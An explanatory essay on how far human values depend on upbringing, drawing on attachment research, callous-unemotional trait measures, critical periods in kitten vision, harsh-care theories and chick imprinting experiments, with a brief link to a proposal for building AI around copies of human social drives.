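# How far human values depend on upbringing, attachment and social environment

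## What it means for values to depend on upbringing

Developmental psychologists have long asked how far a person's values depend on childhood, and behaviour geneticists and animal behaviour researchers have studied the question too. Newborns already have preferences. They look at faces longer than at most other patterns, they tend to cry when they hear another baby cry, and holding calms them. Twenty years later, they may think that cheating is wrong, that family comes first or that animals should not suffer. Researchers disagree about how much of this change requires a particular kind of childhood, with steady care from a few familiar adults.

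Researchers cannot ethically deprive babies of company to study the effects, so they have relied on evidence from orphanages, adoption records, communal nurseries, twins, and monkeys reared alone. The only randomized trial, in Bucharest, moved young children from institutions into foster families.

The question has also come up recently in artificial intelligence, because some researchers want to build AI systems around copies of human innate drives. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes proposes working out which drives underlie human social and moral intuitions, editing them and installing them in an AI. But values depend on both drives and experience, so anyone who copies the drives still has to ask what sort of childhood, if any, the AI would need.

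### Values, drives, skills and good behaviour

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and acts on across situations. Someone who values fairness, for example, will wait their turn at a bus stop, split a bill honestly and object when a manager credits one colleague for another's work. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose questionnaires on values are used worldwide, describes values as beliefs tied to feelings that point to goals and motivate action. He distinguishes them from norms and attitudes because they apply beyond particular actions and situations.

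An innate drive is a motivation or reaction that develops from a person's genes without learning, such as an infant's attraction to faces. The philosopher Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean only "unlearned", so innate drives may still change a lot later. For example, mammals dislike bitter tastes from the start, but people can learn to enjoy them.

Carruthers describes two ways in which learning can build new likings on top of the drives. The first is association, which humans share with rats. Parents who dip broccoli in sugar or peanut butter can get a child to eat it, and after a while the child enjoys plain broccoli for its own sake. The second is belief. In an experiment that Carruthers cites, children who only heard that one made-up group of people was good and another bad took on matching attitudes, while pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things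 had no such effect. This suggests that a child can come to value something on another person's word. Carruthers suspects that humans evolved this sensitivity to belief because it lets a child pick up the values of the surrounding group quickly, and because others tend to notice when someone only pretends to share those values.

Byrnes holds a similar view. In *Social drives 1* he uses "innate drive" only for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and "desire" for anything a person has learned to want as an end in itself because the thought of it came just before a reward. His examples of desires are world peace and a nap. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* he traces even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly, to innate drives.

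Byrnes and Carruthers disagree about how long a learned value lasts. Byrnes holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. If so, a value acquired at five would survive only where something kept rewarding it, perhaps other people's approval or the person's own sympathy, and childhood would matter less than later life. Carruthers takes acquired values to be permanent or nearly so, because animal conditioning studies, as he reads them, show that a learned liking that seems to have faded can come straight back. If he is right, the same value could persist through an adulthood that gives it no support.

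Social skills differ from values. Carruthers points out that people use one such skill, reading others' intentions, to compete as well as to cooperate. A successful swindler, for example, is very good at it. People can also behave well without holding the corresponding values. A pupil who never hits anyone while the teacher is watching may or may not care about the other children. Carruthers similarly distinguishes valuing a norm for its own sake from complying with it strategically.

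A deprived child might fall short on any one of these but not the others. For example, a boy who never learned to read faces may walk past a crying classmate because he doesn't realize the classmate is upset, and a study that counts acts of comforting will record him as uncaring.

### Required input, cue and content

Language development depends on the environment in two ways. Hearing speech or seeing sign is a required input, an experience without which a capacity fails to develop normally. (Developmental scientists call development "experience-expectant" when it relies on input that nearly every member of the species has always received.) The particular language a child hears or sees is content, which a person learns from the surroundings and could have learned differently. For example, a baby born in Lyon and adopted in Osaka grows up speaking Japanese.

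Deaf children who grow up among hearing people, with no sign language around them, invent gesture systems that linguists call home-sign. Carruthers reports that the children use these to tell stories and talk about absent things, and that caregivers often copy the gestures from the child. In the 1980s Nicaragua founded its first school for deaf children, which brought many home-signers together. Within a year or two the first pupils had settled on a shared but simple system. The next generation of pupils gave it a proper grammar, including verb agreement. The children could do without a ready-made language, but developing a full one does seem to require a group of other people who want to communicate.

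It would be easy to make the same mistake about what children need to develop values. If children without mothers turn out badly, that doesn't show that a mother is necessary, because any steady caregiver, or even a few other children, might have been enough.

A cue is an experience that selects among outcomes the organism can already produce. Language offers a contested example. On one version of Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, children are born with a small set of switches, such as whether verbs go before or after their objects, and a little overheard speech sets each one. Puberty offers another. Girls who grow up without a father in the home tend to have their first period earlier, and Carruthers mentions the father's absence as the kind of influence that makes learning hard to separate from maturation. Some researchers think the absence works as a cue, while others suspect that mothers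 and daughters share genes for early maturity. Under either explanation, girls don't learn puberty from their surroundings the way they would learn French.

Khalidi's *Nature and Nurture in Cognition* defends a test of innateness that compares the information in the input with the information in the resulting ability. The test also helps to tell cues from content. If the ability contains much more information than the input that triggered it, most of the detail must have come from the child, which could not be true of the vocabulary of French.

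Nobody has settled which experiences play which role in forming values. A reasonable guess is that children need some sustained care to become concerned for other people at all, and that early danger or safety acts as a cue that tips them towards wariness or trust. The case that experience supplies the content of values is much stronger. Carruthers notes that norms against murder and theft are common to human cultures, but that dress, food, ritual and religion vary immensely. Some societies have sustained child sacrifice.

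Whether upbringing matters depends on whether it supplies content, a cue or a required input. If it supplies content, it obviously matters, provided that "upbringing" includes the whole society and not only the parents. Children of immigrants, for example, usually end up with the accent of the children they play with. If it supplies a cue, even a brief experience may have a large effect, but only within a range that already existed. If it supplies a required input, going without it makes an enormous difference, but once a child has enough, more may do very little.

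### Extreme and ordinary differences

This last property has caused a lot of confusion. Carruthers cites estimates that children under two hear between 60,000 and 215,000 words a week, depending on their families' social and economic position. Children at both ends of this range learn to talk, so a researcher who compared only ordinary homes would correctly find that exposure to speech made almost no difference to whether a child acquired a language. A researcher who compared children from ordinary homes with children who heard no speech would find, also correctly, that it made a great difference.

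The same could hold for values. A study of twins or adoptees in ordinary families might show that parents hardly affect what their children come to care about, but that finding would not apply to a child whom nobody raised. Conversely, the harm done by an orphanage where one nurse looks after twenty babies is no reason to think that a warm home is better for children than an adequate one.

Attachment illustrates both kinds of difference. It is a young child's lasting tie to particular caregivers, whom the child turns to when distressed. In *Infant—Mother Attachment*, the psychologist Ainsworth (1979) wrote that infants form this tie except in extraordinary circumstances, when they have too little interaction with any one caregiver, and that research had not yet specified an acceptable minimum. In ordinary families, practically every baby formed the tie, but its pattern varied with the quality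 of care. Mothers of the babies she classed as secure had responded more sensitively to their babies' signals throughout the first year.

### What the studies measure

Few of the studies ask people what they value, because toddlers cannot fill in questionnaires and most researchers who work with deprived children have been looking for disorders or delays. Most of the studies measure other things, some more closely related to values than others.

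The standard measure of attachment is Ainsworth's Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure for infants of about 12 to 20 months. It has eight episodes, which van Rosmalen, van der Veer and van der Horst (2015), in *Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure*, set out in their history of the method:

1. The caregiver brings the child into an unfamiliar playroom.
2. The child explores while the caregiver stays in the room.
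3. A stranger (a research assistant) comes in and gradually approaches the child.
4. The caregiver leaves, and the child stays with the stranger.
5. The caregiver returns and the stranger leaves.
6. The caregiver leaves again, and the child is alone.
7. The stranger comes back.
8. The caregiver comes back and the stranger leaves.

The procedure takes about 20 minutes. The room, the stranger and the separations put the child under some stress. Coders focus mainly on the two reunions, in episodes 5 and 8, and note whether the child seeks out the caregiver, whether it avoids or resists contact, and how soon it returns to play. In *Exploring Associations Between Infant Attachment, Maternal Sensitivity, and Attention to Maternal Emotion*, for example, coders rated this behaviour on 7-point scales, then scored signs of disorganization from 1 to 9, with a cut-off of 5.5.

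Secure children may cry at the separation, but when the caregiver returns they go to her, settle quickly and resume play. Avoidant children show little distress and ignore or turn away from the caregiver at reunion. Resistant children, also called ambivalent, are intensely upset, seek contact but resist it, and are hard to console. Mary Main and Judith Solomon later added a disorganized class for children who freeze, seem afraid of the caregiver, or cry for her and then turn away. In *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20,720 parent-child pairs, 51.6% of children were secure, 14.7% avoidant, 10.2% resistant and 23.5% disorganized. Disorganization was more common among maltreated children and those adopted from foster or institutional care.

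Attachment theorists interpret the attachment classes as responses to care. According to *The Relation Between Attachment and Depression in Children and Adolescents*, avoidant children have experienced rejection or consistently low sensitivity, resistant children have experienced inconsistent care, and disorganized children have a caregiver who is a source of both comfort and fear. Ainsworth thought her data strongly supported the mother's influence, but she acknowledged two studies suggesting that some resistant babies had been difficult from birth. Classifying children also requires judgement, and in *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, two trained coders who scored the same recordings agreed on the class 81% of the time.

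The strange situation procedure measures what a one-year-old expects of one adult, which is very different from the child's values. Ainsworth came to regret that researchers used it without the home observations that had originally accompanied it. It predicts later social behaviour only weakly. Earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between security and competence with peers at .19. *The predictive validity of the strange situation procedure* (Nivison, Caldo and colleagues, 2023) reports preregistered analyses of two large longitudinal studies. After controls for four demographic factors, none of the correlations between security and social and emotional outcomes rose above roughly .10 to .15. A correlation of .15 accounts for about 2% of the variation between children. Before those controls, security predicted academic skills at least as well as it predicted social and emotional outcomes,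 which weakens the case for treating it as an early sign of moral character.

Disinhibited social engagement means approaching and going off with strangers without the usual wariness, and it is common after early life in an orphanage. Researchers mostly ask caregivers about it, though some test it by having an unfamiliar adult come to the door and invite the child out. It is no more a measure of values than attachment is. A four-year-old who goes off with a stranger lacks a caution that most children have, but may still grow up to be kind and fair.

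Callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others, are closer to values. Researchers usually measure them with the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, a 24-item questionnaire on which respondents rate each statement from 0 to 3. *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Academic Performance in Secondary School Students* describes its three scales: Callousness has 11 items, such as "I do not care who I hurt to get what I want", Uncaring has eight, and Unemotional has five about hiding one's feelings. Researchers can study young children with a version that parents complete. In *Factorial Structure of the Parent-Reported Version of the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Payot, Monseur and Stievenart (2022) used it with 437 Belgian children aged three to nine and found that existing models of how the items group together fitted rather poorly.

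Some of the scales are more useful than others. *Punishment and Reward Sensitivity in Risk-Taking as Potential Mechanisms* gives pooled correlations with psychological and behavioural outcomes of .29 to .35 for the total score and the Callousness and Uncaring scales, but only .05 for the Unemotional scale. Colins, Andershed and colleagues (2015), in *Psychometric Properties of the Original and Short Form of the Inventory*, also found the Unemotional scale weak in a study of 191 girls in detention. Hiding one's feelings apparently has little to do with caring about other people. Even the better scales measure more than concern for others, since one Uncaring item is about caring how well one does at school. A low total score indicates ordinary concern but doesn't show what the person would put first when concerns conflict.

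Prosocial behaviour means helping, sharing and comforting. Researchers measure it by asking parents or teachers how often a child does these things, or by giving the child a chance to do them, for example by dropping something out of reach or providing stickers to divide with someone absent. Unlike a questionnaire, the sticker test requires the child to give something up. But these tests don't show why the child helped or shared, and each covers only one situation, whereas a value has to hold across many.

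Researchers can also measure values directly, with questionnaires. Those based on Schwartz's theory cover ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition and power, and have been used in 82 countries. Individuals rank the ten very differently, but the average rankings are similar in most societies. People can misreport their values, or report the values they would like to have, and they have to be old enough to answer. Most of what is known about the values of children from orphanages is therefore inferred from the other measures, some of which support such inferences much better than others. A twelve-year-old who scores high on callousness and seldom helps anyone probably cares little about other people's welfare, but researchers cannot conclude the same about a child because of insecure attachment at twelve months.

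## Theory: which experiences development relies on

Brain development has a similar difference between required input and content. Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, proposed that mammals store information from their surroundings in two ways. Experience-expectant development stores information that all members of a species can expect to encounter, such as the sight of edges and contrasts. Experience-dependent development stores information particular to one animal's life, such as where to find food or, in humans, the vocabulary of one language.

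They thought that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, form differently in experience-expectant and experience-dependent development. In experience-expectant development, the brain first produces many more synapses than it will keep, without needing experience to trigger them. Activity then determines which survive. Genes need only lay down a rough plan, because ordinary experience reliably fills in the detail. But an animal that misses the experience at the right age may be impaired for life. In experience-dependent development, new synapses form in response to events, and this can happen at any age.

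Much of the evidence for experience-dependent growth comes from rats. In one experiment, rats living in large cages full of toys had 20–25% more synapses per neuron in part of the visual cortex than rats living alone in bare cages. Middle-aged rats moved to such cages also grew larger dendrites, the branches on which most synapses sit. Rats that could only watch, from small cages inside the toy-filled one, learned mazes hardly any better for it. Greenough and colleagues avoided the usual word "enriched" because the toy-filled cages are rich only compared with the dull life of a laboratory rat.

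If values work the same way, a person's religion or table manners would be experience-dependent and open to change at any age, while concern for other people might need some early experience that nothing later could replace. But most of the evidence for the experience-expectant half of the theory comes from vision. The three researchers warned that other brain systems might work differently, and that some early visual growth is a response to experience too.

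### The kitten's closed eye

The best-known evidence comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut soon after birth and opened it again later. The kitten then saw very badly with that eye, and most cells in its visual cortex now responded only to the other eye.

Later work in monkeys explained why. At first, nerve fibres from the two eyes overlap in the visual cortex. As the monkey grows, both sets of fibres gradually retract into alternating bands about 0.4 millimetres wide, each serving one eye. When researchers closed one eye during this process, its fibres retracted more than usual and the open eye's fibres retracted less, so the closed eye ended up with narrower bands than the open one.

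Closing both eyes had a weaker and less lasting effect than closing one, so the effect can't come only from each eye's own lack of light. The two eyes compete for the same cells, and the active eye takes them over.

The effects of deprivation depend heavily on its timing. Closing a kitten's eye does the most harm in the first two months of life and has a negligible effect after three or four months. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* (2021) distinguishes "sensitive" periods, when experience has stronger effects, from "critical" periods, when missing the experience means losing a function permanently. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Vision comes close to having a critical period. Animals that regained patterned light after long deprivation recovered only partly, and in those with overlapping fields of view, about half the neurons in the visual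 cortex never became normal. Greenough and colleagues also mention that people born with cataracts who gained sight through surgery could, for at least two weeks, tell a square from a triangle only by counting the corners.

When the sensitive period ends depends on experience as well as age. Kittens kept in the dark until they were six, eight or even ten months old were still highly sensitive to the closing of one eye. A fairly small amount of normal sight seems to start the process that ends this sensitivity. Young owls fitted with prism spectacles adjust how they locate sounds to match the shifted view. The age at which they lose this ability also depends on their surroundings, and *Brain Development, V* puts it anywhere from 70 to 200 days.

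The effect of experience also depends on brain chemistry. When researchers depleted norepinephrine, a chemical messenger, in the brains of young cats, closing one eye no longer shifted control to the other eye. Restoring norepinephrine to the visual cortex brought the effect back. Neuroscientists have since linked the opening of the critical period in rodents to the maturing of inhibitory cells, and its closing partly to protein nets that form around those cells.

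If social development worked like vision in the dark-reared kittens, a child who had no company at all might stay open to social experience for longer than a child who had the wrong kind of company.

### Any good-enough home

Hubel and Wiesel compared sight with its absence, but did not ask how good visual experience had to be. Parents usually care more about how good a child's environment has to be. The psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann had already coined a term for adequate surroundings, the "average expectable environment", in *Ego Psychology and the Problem of Adaptation* (Hartmann and Rapaport, 1939). He meant the kind of setting in which human capacities first evolved and in which a newborn's capacities can be expected to develop.

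The developmental psychologist Sandra Scarr took up the phrase in a presidential address published in 1992. She claimed that homes within the normal range, which excludes abusive and neglectful ones, are functionally equivalent, and that children from these homes turn out differently mostly because their genes differ. On this view, ordinary parents do about as well for their children as exceptional ones. She held that an infant needs protective adults and a surrounding social group, and that an older child also needs other children and chances to learn how adults live. She also thought that children partly make their own environments. For example, a cheerful baby gets more smiles, and a child who likes reading goes to the library.

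Diana Baumrind and Jacquelyne Faye Jackson published replies to Scarr in 1993. Baumrind, known for classifying parents by how warm and how demanding they were, thought the details Scarr treated as interchangeable made a real difference to children. She also objected that Scarr had not said where the normal range ended. She worried about how believing the theory would affect parents, since those who blame bad behaviour on a child's disposition or friends are less likely to change discipline that isn't working. Jackson argued that the research behind the theory was a poor guide to the development of African American children, and that Scarr's conclusions could discourage programmes meant to help them.

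Baumrind's worry about parents is a reason to be careful with the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. A bigger problem is the lack of a boundary between homes that are good enough and homes that aren't. If a home counts as good enough whenever the child turns out normally, no child could be a counterexample. The claim becomes testable if the boundary is fixed in advance, for instance by counting every home without abuse or neglect. Twin and adoption studies of such homes tend to find small effects of parenting. Maccoby (2000), in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, took a middle position. She thought the evidence clear both that parents influence children and that children's genes affect their behaviour and how their parents treat them.

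Scarr and Baumrind may also have been right about different things. According to *Reassessing Baumrind's framework* (2026), parents who are both warm and demanding tend to have children who do well, but the link is most consistent in Western settings and critics question how far it extends. If it doesn't hold everywhere, human development does not require any single parenting style, though style could still matter a lot to a child in a particular society.

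Scarr was mainly trying to explain differences in intelligence and personality, and her claim is much less plausible for the content of values. A Jain family and a family of cattle ranchers may both provide a good enough home, but their children are unlikely to start adult life with the same view of killing animals. A home could be good enough for a child to develop concern for others and still strongly influence whom the child cares about.

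### Harsh care as a cue

Scarr and her critics agreed that very bad care deprives children of experiences that development relies on. In 1991 the psychologist Jay Belsky and two colleagues had proposed instead that harsh or scarce care works as a cue. Where life was short and other people were unreliable, they argued, our ancestors would have left more descendants by maturing early, having children sooner and investing less in each. A child who receives little care may therefore develop along a path that evolved for such conditions. The link between absent fathers and earlier puberty, if it isn't genetic, would be one example.

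*The role of developmental caregiving programming in modulating our affiliation tendency* (2024) sets out a later version, which distinguishes harshness (how much illness and death there is) from unpredictability (how much harshness varies across time and place). A caregiver in a harsh environment focuses on survival and appears unwilling to invest in the child, who becomes avoidant. In an unpredictable environment, the caregiver is inconsistent and appears unable to invest, and the child becomes ambivalent. Both children try to grow up as fast as they can.

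The same argument could apply to values. Suppose a man raised in a violent neighbourhood trusts almost nobody and helps only his brothers. His upbringing may have lacked an input that his capacity for wider concern needed to develop properly. Alternatively, it may have given him a cue that his surroundings were dangerous, in which case he has the usual capacity but directs it narrowly, as his ancestors might have done in such a place.

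Both accounts predict that people from harsh homes will be warier and less generous on average, so finding that they are doesn't help to decide between them. Their other predictions differ:

- **Abilities.** A missing input should only make things worse. An evolved strategy should involve trade-offs, with some abilities better than those of people from safe homes, such as spotting an angry face quickly.
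- **Later surroundings.** If harsh care is a cue, people who had it should cope better with a harsh adulthood than people from gentle homes do. If it is a missing input, they should cope worse in harsh and gentle surroundings alike.
- **Ancestral precedent.** A strategy can only evolve for conditions that enough infants survived. Many ancestral infants must have lived through poor care, but an infant with nobody to look after it would have died.

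Greenough and colleagues describe cats that saw only horizontal or only vertical lines as kittens. These cats were later better at resolving lines close to the angle they knew than other lines. Under the abilities test, this would count as an adaptation only if they also resolved those lines better than normally reared cats. Similarly, a neglected child who is better at detecting threats than at reading is not necessarily better at detecting threats than other children.

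The test of later surroundings is probably the most informative, but researchers can't assign adults to live in danger. Theory doesn't settle the question either. *A Comprehensive Overview of Stress, Resilience, and Neuroplasticity Mechanisms* (2025) describes a "three-hit" model, in which genes, early environment and later environment together determine how a person responds to stress. Early stress may make someone better able to adapt to later adversity or more vulnerable to it, so the model fits either account.

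The cue account is plausible for harsh families, but much less so for orphanages where infants get almost no individual care, because few infants in ancestral environments could have survived such neglect.

### Is there a sensitive period for caring about others?

Researchers have not shown that caring about others depends on experience in the way that vision does. Several findings support the claim about vision, and each is missing or much weaker for caring about others.

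Depriving rats of sight did specific damage. They did badly on visual tasks but managed equally complex tasks that used other senses. Children who lacked company in orphanages, however, often lacked food and stimulation too, which makes it hard to say what caused any later lack of concern for others.

The same deprivation also did much less harm later on. To show this for children, researchers would have to compare groups deprived for the same length of time but at different ages. But a child who leaves an institution at three has usually spent longer there than a child who leaves at one. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* says that institutional studies support the idea of sensitive periods but cannot easily separate timing from duration. The timing effects reported in Romanian children raise the same difficulty.

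Vision also has a known mechanism. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* (2021) suggests that the emotional brain probably has many overlapping sensitive periods, for functions such as attachment, emotion regulation and social cognition, but that what opens and closes them is poorly understood. Their timing can't be inferred from vision either, because critical periods come at different times for different brain functions (Chelini, Pangrazzi and Bozzi, 2022, *At the Crossroad Between Resiliency and Fragility*). Greenough and colleagues cite synapse counts in human brains that take one or two years to stabilize in the visual cortex but 10 to 14 in the frontal cortex. If concern for others depends heavily on the frontal cortex, a sensitive period for it might last into adolescence.

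Recent reviews make stronger claims, but mostly about outcomes other than values. *Emotional Brain Development* (2025) describes critical periods for the brain regions associated with emotion, starting before birth and lasting until age two. *Developmental Origins of Mental Health and Disorders* (2025) extends the idea from Hubel and Wiesel's work on vision to Harry Harlow's experiments on how isolating infant monkeys affected their later social behaviour. *Adrenarche as a regulator of sensitivity to early adversity* (2026) calls critical periods a general phenomenon of development, but it starts with examples from language, motor skills such as skiing, and the visual cortex. A child could miss the best age for learning a motor skill, or even for learning to regulate emotion, and still come to care about other people.

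Other recent work describes development as open to change for longer. *Adrenarche, social cognition, and the development and evolution of autism spectrum traits* (2025) argues that early attachment plays a significant role in social skills, but that traits such as empathizing keep changing through childhood and adolescence. *Cascading model of causal relationships in EMS ontogeny* (2026) maps the psychologist Erik Erikson's stages of life onto biological sensitive periods, which it describes as phases of increased plasticity that never close completely. This proposal is theoretical, and matching a stage to a sensitive period doesn't show that the period exists.

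Kittens seem to have a sensitive period for social life as well as for sight. During this period, which vets and breeders call socialisation, kittens most readily form good or bad associations with people and other animals. Writers disagree about whether to call the period sensitive or critical, according to *Socialising kitties* (2025). The kittens become at ease with people, which is quite different from caring about them.

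### What the expected input might be

Hubel and Wiesel studied how vision develops by withholding light. Researchers who study concern for others don't yet know which experience plays the equivalent role in its development, and there are at least four candidates.

The traditional view is that development relies on one stable caregiver, but the species as a whole probably could not count on children having a single devoted caregiver. Sensitive periods do cluster in early childhood, when, as *Cognitive Functioning of Children in Out-of-Home Care* (2023) points out, most of what a child experiences comes through its primary caregivers. But *What we have changed our minds about* (2017) reviews objections from anthropologists, who note that in some societies people other than the parents do much of the caring. It also cites the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who worked in a desperately poor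 community and saw mothers show little sorrow when infants died, then become loving mothers to later children.

Care from any responsive person is a better candidate for an experience that development relies on, because no infant could have survived without somebody to feed and protect it. Greenough and colleagues suspected that infants produce some expected experiences largely by themselves. A baby's smiles and noises, for example, may draw adults into talking in a way the baby can follow. This requires someone to respond, but not always the same person. *Annual Research Review* (2026), which pools the results of earlier meta-analyses, found that caregivers' sensitivity was strongly associated with attachment, cognition and language, and less strongly with social and emotional problems, which are closer to values. These associations don't show that sensitivity caused the outcomes.

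Other children are also present in nearly every society, and some psychologists think that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from them. *Social influences on ontogenetic development* (Rodriguez Buritica, van den Bos and colleagues, 2026) describes family as the dominant social influence in childhood, with peers becoming more important in adolescence. Because their influence grows later, peers are more likely to supply the content of values than the earliest input that development requires.

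Language seems the least likely to be necessary for concern to begin. Toddlers start trying to comfort people in their second year, when many can say only a few words. But it is hard to see how anyone could come to value the welfare of people not yet born, or a fair trial for a stranger, without a language to think about them in.

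## Imprinting experiments: an innate drive that takes its target from the environment

Newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings start following their mother within about a day. They learn what she looks like, and afterwards they seek her out and avoid strangers. Biologists call this filial imprinting, and it is the best understood case of a drive whose object comes from experience. The bird is born with the urge to stay close to something and learns what that something is. In nature this is nearly always the mother, though a gosling without a mother may follow a boot or a box.

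In the 1870s, the naturalist Douglas Spalding gave the first scientific description of imprinting. He hooded chicks as they hatched. Those he unhooded early followed him, but those he unhooded at about four days old fled. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* notes that imprinting became famous through a later zoologist, Konrad Lorenz, whose goslings followed him as if he were a goose. Lorenz thought that imprinting could happen only during a short period early in life and that nothing could reverse it.

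### How researchers measure imprinting

Most experiments use domestic chicks, which can walk on the day they hatch and need no parent to keep them alive. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The chicks hatch in a dark incubator, so they have seen nothing.
2. At about a day old, each chick goes into a running wheel facing a rotating object lit from inside. Half the chicks see a red box and half a blue cylinder. Researchers often play a recording of a hen's call, which makes imprinting more effective.
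3. After 15 minutes to an hour or two, the chick returns to the dark.
4. Later, the chick chooses between the box and the cylinder.

The preference score is the percentage of the chick's total approach that it directs towards the familiar object. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. Researchers train some chicks on each object because, if every chick trained on the red box, an inborn liking for red would look like learning.

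Fifteen minutes of training can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces about the same preference score but makes the preference harder to weaken. In one experiment, spending half an hour with the other object the next day significantly reduced the preference of chicks that had trained for 15 minutes, but not of those that had trained for an hour. Sleep also affects the preference. Chicks that could rest undisturbed in the hours after training had an average preference score of 84.8, compared with 56.2 for chicks whose wheel turned briefly every half hour, even though those chicks could rest later.

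The length of exposure can affect whether a chick prefers a familiar object or a new one. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes chicks that saw a red or yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure they pressed for the new colour, and after an hour they pressed for the familiar one. A brief preference for slight novelty may help a chick learn to recognise its mother from several angles.

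The sensitive period usually lasts several days, though its length varies a lot. Its start depends partly on developmental age, because ducklings' readiness to imprint is closely tied to how long ago the embryo began to grow. Imprinting helps to end the period, because a chick that has learned one object avoids others. The active form of thyroid hormone peaks in the brain around hatching, and blocking its production prevents imprinting. Injecting the hormone keeps the period open for several more days, but not beyond about ten days after hatching.

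### An inborn bias and a learning system

Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis developed the idea that two separate systems produce a chick's attachment. One is an unlearned bias towards things that look or move like animals. The other learns the features of a particular object.

The learning system depends on a region called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM, which makes up about 3% of the telencephalon, the main part of the forebrain. Chicks don't imprint if researchers remove the IMM from both sides of the brain before training, and McCabe reports that the operation had no detectable side effects on behaviour. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses for five hours, at one of two rates. The chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate they had received, so the pulses had given them a preference for something they had never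 seen.

Evidence for a separate bias came from comparing several lesion experiments. Damage to the IMM eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders, but only weakened the preference of chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Something other than learning in the IMM was apparently drawing them to the fowl. Johnson and Horn then took the stuffed fowl apart and showed chicks the pieces in various arrangements. They found that the preference depended on the head and neck, and later work showed that the important feature was the natural arrangement of the eyes and beak. The bias is crude, since it also draws chicks to a stuffed duck or even a polecat, which is a predator. It doesn't appear in chicks that sit quietly in the dark, but handling them is enough to bring it out.

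Like brain damage, a drug that depletes norepinephrine, the chemical messenger involved in the kittens' visual development, can impair imprinting without abolishing the bias. Damage that impaired the bias but spared learning would strengthen the case for two systems, but *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that no forebrain lesion tested up to 2011 had affected the bias.

On this account, the bias draws the chick towards something likely to be a hen, and the learning system then attaches the chick to that particular hen. Johnson and others proposed that a similar pair of processes explains how human babies come to recognise faces. Research on monkeys gives this some support. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months still preferred faces to other things. Their preference then narrowed to human or monkey faces, depending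 on which they saw first.

### What chicks prefer before they have learned anything

Giorgio Vallortigara, Elisabetta Versace and their colleagues have since found many more unlearned preferences by testing chicks that hatched in the dark. *When shapes are more than shapes* lists several. Chicks approach objects that start moving by themselves, change speed, or travel in the direction they are facing. They prefer human faces to scrambled versions, even if they have never seen a face. *A spontaneous gravity prior* (Bliss, Vasas and colleagues, 2023) reports that chicks also prefer objects that move upwards, which only living things do consistently.

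Chicks don't respond to every sign of life, however. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) found no preference for objects that kept their bodies pointing the same way (*Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*). It is also unclear how many of these preferences lead to attachment. McCabe points out that a chick may approach a moving object as possible prey.

Justin Wood and his colleagues study the learning system by controlling everything a chick sees. As *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) explains, each chick lives alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. Even the food is loose grain, because a heap of grain, unlike an object, has no fixed shape. The chick might spend its first week with one virtual object, seen from a limited range of angles, while cameras track its movements. Chicks raised this way can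 recognise the object from new angles. But learning depends on what they see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) tried to produce imprinting in simulated animals with no inborn liking for faces or company. The agents' only reward, apart from small penalties for moving, came from seeing things they had failed to predict. Each agent grew up in a simple room with one moving object, and later spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape. This worked only if learning stopped after a while, because otherwise the agent would keep moving towards new things out of curiosity.

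In another of their experiments, agents that grew up with others clustered together when tested, while agents that grew up alone largely ignored the others. So a drive as general as curiosity can make an agent sociable if it grows up in company. Real chicks have social preferences before they have seen anything, so this doesn't show that they imprint out of curiosity.

### Can imprinting be reversed?

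Lorenz's claim that imprinting is irreversible turned out to be too strong. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks saw a green ball and later a blue one, or the other way round. They soon preferred the first ball, but switched their preference after long exposure to the second. Chicks that had switched to a second object could still imprint on a third. Nine hours of living with other chicks also weakened the preference for an artificial object.

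The first attachment persists, though. In a later experiment, chicks that had switched to a second object began to prefer the first one again after three days in isolation. Bolhuis and Patrick Bateson tested whether the chicks had forgotten both objects and fallen back on an inborn liking for one of them. They presented two very different objects in both orders, and the chicks eventually went back to preferring whichever came first.

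Lorenz was therefore wrong that a bird can't form a new attachment, though the first one does have a lasting advantage, as he thought. Carruthers's view that acquired values are nearly permanent draws on similar results from animal conditioning studies, where a liking that seems to have faded comes back. But a chick's preference for a green ball may work differently from a person's commitment to honesty.

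### Sexual imprinting

Early experience can also influence an animal's choice of mate, an effect called sexual imprinting, but animals don't always prefer the most familiar mates. Japanese quail of both sexes preferred first cousins to the birds they had grown up with, perhaps because this balances the risks of inbreeding against those of mating with birds that are too different. Some researchers see a human parallel in the lack of sexual interest between people raised together on kibbutzim.

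In *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998) studied sheep and goats, which, like humans, form close bonds with individual offspring. They gave 21 newborn lambs to goats and 18 newborn kids to sheep (Discover, *Maa-Maa's Boys*, 1998). As adults, the males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after living only with their own species. The females were less affected. Times Higher Education reported that the fostered kids could mix freely with other goats throughout childhood, so the males weren't just choosing the only kind of female they had known.

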